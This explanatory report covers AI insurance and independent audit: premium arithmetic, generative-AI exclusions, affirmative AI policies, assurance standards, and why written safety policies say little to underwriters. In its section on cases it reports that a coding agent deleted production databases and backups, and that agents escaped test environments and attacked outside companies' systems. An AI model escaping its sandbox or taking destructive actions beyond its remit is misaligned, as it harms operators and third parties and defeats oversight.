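# Insurance and independent audit of AI systems: what can be inspected and what can be priced

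## What do insurers and auditors need to know before they commit themselves?

Insurance of AI systems transfers the cost of the harm a system causes from the firm that built or uses it to an insurer, for a fee. In an independent audit, an outsider examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and signs a conclusion for other people to rely on. Both trades are older than computers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of marine insurance to fourteenth-century Italy, and accountants have long signed opinions on company accounts. AI is awkward for both trades because another firm wrote the software and it may behave differently after its next update. An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price, has to commit an insurer's money to it, and an auditor has to sign a conclusion about it.

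### The firms behind one refund

Suppose an airline puts a customer-service agent on its website. When a passenger writes that her flight never left, the agent looks up the booking, reads the refund rules and sends money to her card. This fits Trout and colleagues' definition of an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that takes an instruction in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that only answers questions can also cost a company money. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline lost the resulting case and had to honour the discount.

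Three firms may be involved in the refund. The model provider trains the general-purpose model. The developer builds an agent on that model, writing the agent's instructions and connecting it to the booking and payment systems. The airline is the deployer, the firm that uses the agent. One company can fill more than one of these roles. The term "developer" is also used in other ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for companies that train the most capable models or significantly extend them.

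The provider, the developer and the airline each hold a different part of the evidence. The provider has the training records and its own test results. The developer knows which tools the agent can use and what stops it from misusing them. Only the airline knows how many refunds go out and how large they get. An underwriter who insures the airline deals with the airline, and may have to decide without seeing much of the evidence the other two hold.

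### How an insurer arrives at a price

An insurer sells a promise to pay if certain events happen, and learns what the promise cost only after selling it. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, therefore builds the price from estimates. Exposure is the unit in which the insurer measures activity, such as one house for one year in home insurance or a hundred dollars of payroll in American workers' compensation. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim.

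Scaled down to a hundred houses, their worked example runs as follows. Five owners make a claim during the year, so the frequency is 5%. The average claim costs $3,000. The expected loss is 5% of $3,000, or $150 a house. The insurer charges $200. The remaining $50 is the loading, which pays for handling claims, for brokers' commissions, offices and taxes, and leaves something for profit. In general:

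premium = (exposure × frequency × severity) + loadings

Across the hundred houses the insurer collects $20,000 and pays out $15,000, which gives a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 75%.

Part of the loading has to pay for capital, because claims can exceed premiums in a bad year. In the same small example, if claims are independent and each costs exactly $3,000, a seventh claim brings the total to $21,000, more than the insurer collected. Seven or more claims will occur in nearly one year in four. In a book of two million houses, the size Werner and Modlin use, the number of claims would rarely differ from 100,000 by as much as 1%. A larger book doesn't help when one cause leads to claims on many policies at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is a serious concern in AI because a great many agents run on a handful of models.

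Insurers use past claims only so far as they help predict the coming year. Actuaries adjust them for inflation and for changes in the law and the mix of customers. These adjustments are fairly small for houses. But if a model provider replaces its model in June, the airline's claims from the previous year relate to a product that no longer exists. Trout and colleagues therefore want underwriters to use fresh tests of the system as well as loss records.

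They also list what makes a risk easier to insure: many similar, independent units, accidental losses with a definite time, place, amount and cause, a calculable chance of loss, and a premium that customers can afford. A house fire meets most of these criteria. If an AI agent has been misquoting the refund rules since some unknown date in spring, the time and cause of the loss are hard to establish, even if each wrong refund is small and easy to count.

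### Who bears which part of a loss

Insurers seldom cover a whole loss. The deductible is the part the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. If each of the hundred houses has a $500 deductible and every claim exceeds it, the insurer's average payment falls to $2,500 per claim and its expected loss to $125 a house. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually over a year, often with lower limits for a single claim or a particular scenario. A low limit lets an insurer cover a risk it barely understands, because it caps the insurer's loss even when the odds of a claim are unknown.

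Insurers buy insurance too, from reinsurers that take on a share of their losses, either on a whole class of policies or on one large policy. Many insurers also delegate decisions to a managing general agent, a specialist firm that picks customers, sets terms and sometimes handles claims. Trout and colleagues note that such firms are common in niche lines like cyber insurance and, increasingly, AI. One company may therefore examine the airline's agent while the insurer and its reinsurer bear the losses.

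Insurers distinguish losses by who suffers them. If the agent refunds the wrong passengers, the airline itself loses money, which is a first-party loss. If the agent gives a passenger bad advice and the passenger sues, the airline faces a liability to someone else. Businesses already hold several policies that could cover these losses.

| Policy | What it ordinarily pays for | A claim the refund agent might provoke |
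|---|---|---|
| General liability | Others' claims for bodily injury, property damage and personal injury | The agent approves a dangerous item for the hold, and it burns other people's luggage |
| Errors and omissions ("professional indemnity" in Britain and Europe) | Mistakes or negligence in professional services; a technology version covers technology products and services | The airline sues the developer over months of wrong refunds |
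| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, outages and the cost of responding to them | An attacker talks the agent into handing over booking records |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that a company's leaders mismanaged it or misled investors | Shareholders sue over what the board told them about the agent |

Insurers disagree about whether the wording of a given policy would cover any of these claims. An insurer also does not know of a claim until someone reports it, and its estimate of the claim's cost can change as the facts come in. Werner and Modlin warn that reported losses may not match the final cost for many years. An insurer can therefore renew a policy before it knows whether the last one made money.

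### Why insurers want to look inside

If fifty of the hundred houses have a 2% chance of a claim and the other fifty have an 8% chance, the average is still 5%. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart charges everyone $200, although the expected loss is $60 for a careful owner and $240 for a careless one. Careful owners start to leave because the cover is poor value for them. If they all leave, the insurer collects $200 a house and expects to pay out $240. This is called adverse selection, where the riskier customers buy the cover because the insurer cannot distinguish them from the safer ones. Raising everyone's price only drives out the remaining careful owners. An inspection that sorts the houses would let the insurer quote $80 and $320 at the same 75% loss ratio, and keep both groups.

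Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem among the companies that train AI models. Careful companies pay for safety work, but less careful rivals can make much the same claims while spending less. A credible audit would let customers and insurers tell them apart.

Moral hazard begins once the policy is in force. An airline that no longer bears the cost of wrong refunds may stop paying staff to review the large ones. Even a thorough examination before the sale will miss this, because the carelessness comes afterwards. Insurers respond with deductibles, which leave the customer with part of the loss, and with checks during the life of the policy. Both do little to change how outsiders behave. Trout and colleagues cite research suggesting that ransomware insurance has made ransomware more profitable for criminals, and inspecting the policyholder's software will not change that.

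Inspection also costs money, and customers pay for it through the loading. An insurer wouldn't spend $100 inspecting a house that brings in $200 a year in premium. A more expensive inspection can be worth the cost for a policy with a limit in the millions, which is one reason small firms often get a questionnaire and large ones may get a technical test.

### What an auditor sells

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The international standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, 2022) sets the general rules for such work outside financial accounts. It requires the practitioner to gather enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion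 about how something measures up against criteria, so that people other than the responsible party can have more confidence in the result.

Suppose the airline states that from January to June its agent paid only the refunds that its written policy allowed. The criteria are the written policy and an agreed threshold for how large an error must be to count. The evidence comes from refund records, payment data and tests of the agent's controls. The choice of criteria can decide the result. The standard's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. An airline could pass on one measure and fail on the other without any change in its agent or passengers.

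The auditor also states how much confidence the work supports. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor might recalculate a sample of refunds, test whether the block on large payments works, and get confirmation from the card processor. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the airline's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, perhaps interviewing staff and checking whether quarterly refund totals look plausible, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader can mistake this for a positive opinion. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues expand the two levels to four for companies at the frontier of AI,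 and at the lowest the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says.

Accountants call the work an attestation engagement when the auditor checks someone else's measurements, as with the airline's statement, and a direct engagement when the auditor does the measuring. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner settle the tests in advance, and the practitioner reports the findings without an overall conclusion. An underwriter who wants to know how many of 1,000 test conversations ended in a wrong refund may find that count more useful than a signed opinion.

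Engineers and product regulators use their own vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint international standard, defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure, such as the agent's error rate on a fixed list of requests. Inspection means examining the thing and deciding whether it meets requirements, which may require professional judgement. Attestation has a broader meaning than in accounting and covers any formal statement that conformity has been demonstrated. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and certification if an independent body does. A consultant who audits the airline on its behalf and under its control still counts as the airline. The standard adds that an attestation gives no legal or contractual guarantee by itself.

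Certifiers and laboratories can themselves be accredited, which means an authoritative body has confirmed that they are competent and impartial. Britain had little accreditation of this kind for AI when the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) appeared. The roadmap reported that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and that the quality of their products and services was unclear. It also found that none of the existing certifications of skill in AI assurance were issued by an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

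### Who pays for a mistake

An insurer that misjudges the refund agent pays the claims, whereas an auditor that misjudges it may lose clients or face a lawsuit but does not owe the passengers their money merely because its conclusion was wrong. The auditor may owe something to an insurer that relied on the report, depending on the facts and the country's law. Trout and colleagues conclude that assurance firms lack a financial stake proportionate to the risks they assess, and that insurers, who have one, will push them to do better work. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and stands to gain if readers agree. The point about incentives is sound, but an insurer's stake ends at the policy limit, and an insurer can also protect itself by excluding AI losses altogether, without anyone learning more about the agent.

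Underwriters and auditors also need different kinds of knowledge. The underwriter needs numbers for the coming year: how often the agent will fail, what a failure will cost, and how much the airline will use it. The auditor's conclusion usually concerns a period that has ended. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants suggests that a report on internal controls may need to warn readers that past effectiveness has no bearing on future periods, because conditions change and compliance can slip. Auditors also do not ordinarily express their level of assurance as a number, so "fairly stated in all material respects" does not give the underwriter a frequency to multiply by $3,000.

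Insurers and auditors also have different options when evidence is thin. An underwriter who knows little about the agent can still insure the airline, but with a higher loading on the premium, a larger deductible and a lower limit. An auditor cannot make up for missing evidence by charging a higher fee. If the gap is small, the auditor can qualify the conclusion; if it is too large for that, the auditor has to decline to give one or resign.

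## Who covers losses caused by AI today?

Most businesses rely on policies that don't mention AI. If the airline's refund agent approves a dangerous item for the hold and it burns other people's luggage, the airline will claim on its general liability policy. The insurer may well have to pay, although it never considered AI when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, a figure they credit to Aon, a large insurance broker that employs three of the co-authors. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells the alternative, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI and charges for that risk.

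The 90% can only be a rough estimate, because insurers seldom know which of their customers use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, surveyed 144 people in that market. The survey found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they wrote policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

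A policy that doesn't mention AI can still help a policyholder. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies may cover new AI risks. But the policyholder may have to fight for payment. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that lawyers can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure, and each description leads to a different policy. The insurer, meanwhile, has taken on a risk without charging for it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

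### What insurers have started to exclude

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which includes chatbots that only talk as well as agents that move money. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each exclusion removes from coverage.

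| Exclusion | Policy | What it removes | A claim it would probably remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI | The burned luggage |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury | The agent wrongly tells one passenger that another is a fraudster |
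| CG 35 08 | The part of general liability that covers products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | A builder sizes a beam with AI, and the ceiling later falls on the owner |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims over using or developing AI, over the company's AI procedures, and over failing to spot AI content made by others | Shareholders sue over what the board told them about the agent |

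How much these clauses exclude depends heavily on the words "arising out of". Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Berkley's exclusion extends to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which CSIS reads to mean that a policyholder could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. No leading court case has settled how broadly any of these clauses apply.

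Insurers in the regulated part of the American market have to file a new exclusion with state regulators before they can use it. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed during the year. These numbers don't show how many customers have lost cover, because insurers don't always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, filed one and said it had no current plans to use it. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use at once, to keep their options open. Customers then risk having the clause added at their next renewal with little warning.

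Newer figures have the same limitation. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these were in force, which means that an insurer is now allowed to attach the clause to policies. One insurer filing in many states produces many records. The count also leaves out the "non-admitted" market, where insurers cover unusual risks without filing their wording in this way. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Later in the year, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still called the rollout limited. It advised companies to worry more about old exclusions, such as those for professional services or data loss,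 which an insurer could also invoke against an AI claim.

Some insurers cover losses caused by AI but cap what they will pay for them, which a customer who checks only for exclusions would miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might collect only $500,000 on an AI claim.

### Policies that name AI

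Leung and colleagues list 14 products and endorsements (clauses that change an existing policy) that explicitly cover AI losses. Most of the separate AI policies come from young managing general agents, and Lloyd's insurers often provide the money.

Armilla, one of these firms, covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents where no cyber event has occurred. Under an arrangement with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, a separate policy with a $10 million limit covers hacking and data breaches, and rules agreed in advance determine which policy pays. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January (Armilla AI, 2026). Testudo, a similar firm, pays legal costs and damages when outsiders bring claims over AI outputs, up to $9.25 million per customer (FinTech Global, *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*). That would help the airline if a passenger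 sued over bad advice, but it would not cover refunds sent to the wrong cards, because those are the airline's own (first-party) loss.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. An AI vendor promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise and pays if measured performance falls short. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* gives aiSure's limit as up to $50 million. AIUC also offers up to $50 million, for failures of AI agents, and ties the cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. Trout and colleagues consider limits of this size 10 to 100 times too small for the largest corporate deployments and describe the products as expensive and often narrow.

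Other insurers have added AI coverage to policies their customers already buy. AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement for its cyber policies in October 2024. CFC, a London specialist insurer, added explicit AI wording to seven product lines in June 2026, including cyber, professional liability, and technology errors and omissions. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

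Cowbell, a cyber insurer and the newest entrant, has announced something close to a policy for the refund agent. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it covers small and medium-sized American businesses when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. The policy can pay for misdirected transactions and runaway AI usage charges as well as claims by outsiders, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. An airline is probably too large for it, but an online shop with a similar agent could buy it from 1 January 2027.

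These sellers refuse some customers. Armilla avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications, Newsmax reports. When Testudo launched its policy, it would not insure companies that sell generative AI or that customise a general-purpose model to build a product, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It wanted to insure companies that use such products, which would include the airline but not the developer of its agent. Policies can also restrict what they cover. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. If the airline's provider swapped its model in June, a policy that named only the old model might not cover a loss in July. Hardly any company can explain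 why a large language model produced a particular answer, so a black-box exclusion, read strictly, would leave very little insured.

### What the sellers ask first

An underwriter can price an ordinary technology policy largely from the applicant's revenue, headcount and sector. But a price based on revenue would be the same for two airlines of equal size, even if one lets its AI agent pay refunds and the other has a clerk approve refunds the agent drafts. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether the system recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its task is, who is responsible for it, and what its test and incident logs contain.

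Depending on the seller, an AI insurance policy may rest on a thorough test of the system or on a short form. Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before it agrees to insure them, and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. Underwriters at Beazley, another Lloyd's insurer, ask applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the firm can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model provider, the application and the business. That is more than an ordinary technology underwriter would ask about, but an hour is too short to examine much of an AI system.

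### How much is covered

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by checking 55 AI threats against a total of 26 products, older policies and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, 53% were claims of cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. Fabricated answers ("hallucinations") and copyright infringement were among the threats with the most cover on offer. No product openly covered employees' use of AI tools that their company had not approved, or the failure of one model affecting customers of many insurers at once.

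The 53% figure is based on advertising. Leung and colleagues counted hallucination as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, and they call their total an upper bound. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, found much less cover. It checked 14 AI risks against eight ordinary lines of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Some of those exclusions have little to do with AI. Stolen money, for instance, generally falls under a separate crime policy whether or not the thief used a deepfake. The Geneva Association also left out specialist AI policies, which make up much of the cover Leung and colleagues found, so both results can be roughly right.

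### The cases behind the wording

Insurers cite a few disputes involving very different sums. Air Canada lost a case in 2024 over a refund policy its chatbot had invented and was ordered to pay 812 Canadian dollars. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI-written search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. CSIS puts that claim at $110 million and lists it alongside amounts that companies actually lost or agreed to pay. The claim was still unresolved in mid-2026, so the figure is what Wolf River is seeking and may be very different from what Google pays, if it pays anything.

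The ISO forms would treat these cases differently. Wolf River's complaint is about defamation, which both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 exclude. The Air Canada passenger lost only money, which a general liability policy doesn't ordinarily cover, so an airline would need professional liability cover for such a claim. The Air Canada case, the most famous chatbot case in the insurance debate, is therefore a poor example of what the most widely discussed exclusions do.

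Cyber insurers have more trouble with cases that involve no conventional attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. A cyber policy that requires unauthorised access might not cover the loss, because nobody had broken in.

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies' systems. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policy wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published in August. They were mostly clarifying that existing cover still applied. QBE said it still covered losses from a conventional cyber incident set off by AI. Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, for a single model that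 causes losses at many organisations and for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision.

One of those attacks hit Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (3 December 2026), the law firm Stewarts expects a victim in that position to have reasonable prospects of claiming under its own cyber policy, since typical wording covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. The company whose agent did the damage would find it harder to claim, because its cyber policy may require a "system failure" as the contract defines it, and its errors and omissions policy will generally require an allegation that the company itself did something wrong. Stewarts adds that exclusions that would leave the victim without cover are not yet widespread in cyber insurance.

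### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Jones Day compares AI with pollution and cyber risk, where insurers also added exclusions to ordinary policies and tried to sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the new exclusions to create "repurchase demand". Erin Kenneally, who warned in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies had lost AI cover without knowing it, had just started a company to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. Carrier Management notes that an often-quoted statistic, that American generative AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, uses data from Testudo. The statistic also starts from a year before ChatGPT existed, when there was very little to sue over.

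Surveys may overstate demand for AI cover. More than 90% of business insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they needed it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, but they did not have to commit to buying. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* reports that demand has not caught up with the new products because losses "haven't materialized at scale".

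The sales motive doesn't explain everything, because most cyber insurers chose to keep covering AI in August when they could have excluded it and sold the coverage back at a higher price. The lawyers who tell companies that their old policies should pay also have a financial interest, since they earn fees when policyholders fight insurers. The filings are public, and their wording is broad regardless of who benefits from pointing it out.

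Premiums and claims would be better evidence, but no public totals seem to exist for AI policies. Deloitte forecasts up to $4.8 billion in annual premiums worldwide by 2032, about a third of the value of the cyber insurance market in 2025. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI policies, premiums and loss ratios separately, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance.

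## Why does a written safety policy give an insurer little to price?

Some insurers that consider covering AI ask whether the applicant has a governance or usage policy for it, according to Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Suppose the airline with the refund agent has one. Its managers promise that the agent will follow the refund rules, that staff will review unusual payments and that engineers will test the agent regularly. These promises describe what the managers intend, not the condition of the airline's controls. To find out whether anyone looked at last Tuesday's $4,000 refund, an insurer would have to check the payment records.

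Even a sincere, detailed safety policy gives an underwriter no frequency, severity or measure of exposure. If the airline promises to review every refund above $500, the underwriter still doesn't know how many such refunds there are, how often the agent gets them wrong or how many errors the reviewers miss. Two airlines could adopt the same policy even if one pays 1,000 refunds a month and the other pays 100,000.

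Having a written safety policy doesn't set an applicant apart, because a careless company can produce one almost as easily as a careful company can. A consultant can supply a template, and a language model can draft a policy in minutes. The careless company can also stop following its policy after the underwriter has read it.

### What the document is worth in dollars

An invented example shows how little a written safety policy changes an insurer's estimate of expected loss. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 700 are careful, with an expected loss of $10,000 a year each, and 300 are careless, with an expected loss of $60,000 a year each, for an average of $25,000. A written safety policy exists at 95% of the careful applicants and 90% of the careless ones, while 90% of the careful and 20% of the careless would pass a technical test of their AI system.

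| What the insurer knows | Careful applicants | Careless applicants | Expected loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 300 | $25,000 |
| Has a safety policy | 665 | 270 | about $24,400 |
| Has no safety policy | 35 | 30 | about $33,100 |
| Passes the test | 630 | 60 | about $14,350 |
| Fails the test | 70 | 240 | about $48,700 |

At the 75% loss ratio from the house example, the insurer would charge about $33,300 if it knew nothing. The safety policy would justify a discount of about 2%, to $32,600. Passing the test would lower the premium to $19,100.

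The size of the discount depends on how much more often careful applicants have the evidence than careless ones do:

odds of being careless, given the evidence = odds before × (share of careless applicants with it ÷ share of careful applicants with it)

Before the insurer learns anything, the odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43. The safety policy multiplies them by 90/95, lowering them to 0.41. The test multiplies them by 20/90, lowering them to less than 0.10.

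An applicant with no safety policy looks worse than average, so insurers have some reason to ask about it. But only 65 of the 1,000 applicants have no policy, and more than half of those are careful. These applicants would write a safety policy if insurers charged them extra, and the question would then stop being useful. Companies may also learn to pass a test without becoming safer, though that usually takes more work than writing a document.

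A real insurer would not know these percentages until it had compared its applicants' documents and test results with their later claims. No such comparison for AI insurance seems to be public.

### Do companies do what they have written?

Trout and colleagues point to a gap between two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests that underwriters may be too trusting, but it doesn't establish this, because the surveys covered different populations, "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and the first survey was about AI in general while the second was about agents.

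The large AI companies provide better evidence because they have made public promises that outsiders can check. Most of these promises concern dangers much more serious than a wrong refund. The companies also have more safety staff than an ordinary policyholder, and more people watching them.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on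 protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the company may have kept it in private. An insurer relying on the same documents cannot tell a promise kept privately from a broken one. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many earned full marks because they made no audio or image models.

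A later set of promises, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, committed companies to publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately high, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework that came third.

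Those scores measure what the companies promised, and Stelling and colleagues warn that the companies' actual practices may be better or worse. They cite one clear failure, in which xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. More often, the commitment was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept it.

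Companies also rewrite their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of these frameworks. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions left out 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. They left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded independently.

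Some weakened commitments may have been sensible corrections. A bigger problem for an underwriter is that companies changed a document's text nine times while keeping the same web address or version label. Two insurers could each hold a "version 2" containing different promises. Zhu could at least find old copies of public documents, but the airline's safety policy is internal, so its insurer would learn of a change only by asking for the new text.

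### What the document does after a loss

A written safety policy becomes more useful to an insurer after something has gone wrong, because it sets out who had to approve a refund and who had to act when the agent misbehaved. If a passenger sues and the airline followed a sensible policy, its lawyers can argue that it took reasonable care, which helps the liability insurer that would otherwise pay. If the airline ignored its policy, the passenger's lawyer can use the payment log to show the breach. In California, a large AI developer that violates its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

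American law also allows an insurer to seek to rescind a policy if the customer misrepresented or concealed material facts when applying, as the broker Lockton explains in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*. A rescinded policy ceases to exist for all purposes. A false statement must be material to the risk to justify rescission, but it need not relate to the claim.

The case in Lockton's title concerned multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* quotes the forms Travelers later filed in court. ICS answered "yes" when the application asked whether it required multi-factor authentication "for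 administrative or privileged access". On a separate attestation, it answered "yes" for all internal and remote administrator access to its "endpoints/servers". The cover began on 4 April, with a limit of $1 million.

In May, attackers installed ransomware on an ICS server. Travelers investigated and sued on 6 July. In its complaint, which Insurance Journal quotes in *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" and that it would not have issued the policy had it known. Travelers already knew that hackers had used an ICS administrator's username and password in a December 2020 attack, because ICS had disclosed the attack when applying and said it had since improved its security.

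H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter for health-sector security staff, said that Travelers appeared to have a strong case. Taft, a law firm, was less sure, because the application question didn't mention servers and the signatory had certified the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief. Taft argued that, under Illinois law, that qualification might have required Travelers to prove he knew the answers were false.

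No judge had to decide the case, because on 26 August the two sides asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", with each paying its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The ICS president who had signed the attestation in March also signed this agreement, which left ICS with no insurance for the attack. Travelers avoided the claim, but it had already accepted a customer that it said it would have refused. A technician can check whether a server asks for a second proof of identity before an insurer sells a policy.

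An insurer that wants to rescind a policy over an omission may have to prove that the omission was material. Call One, a telecommunications company, left blank a question on its 2018 renewal form about changes in claims or circumstances, although the city of Chicago had been auditing its taxes since 2016. In September 2025 a federal court in Illinois allowed the insurer, Berkley, to rescind the policy. Insurance Law Alert's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that an underwriter's general testimony that he had relied on the form did not prove materiality, but testimony that he would have refused the application or charged more could have been enough. The court still found the omission material because a reasonably careful person who knew of the audit would at least have reconsidered the premium.

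By that reasoning, a vague AI safety policy is a poor basis for rescission. An insurer that charges the same premium whatever the document contains may struggle to show that an error in it was material. A "commitment to responsible AI" is also hardly a statement of fact, so a court could not easily find it false, as it could a "yes" about servers.

### The case for asking about governance

Underwriters have a good reason to ask how a company governs its AI. Insurance usually runs for a year, and the airline's agent may change several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, but they class governance and safety culture among the slower-moving subjects that auditors can assess periodically. The people who notice a jump in refunds, switch the agent off and decide whether to install an update may still be in their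 jobs at the end of the year. If they are competent, they will catch errors that nobody thought to test for at the start.

Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is some indirect evidence that the kind of organisation making a promise may matter. But the Forum's members include some of the world's largest technology companies, and publishing more raises a company's score.

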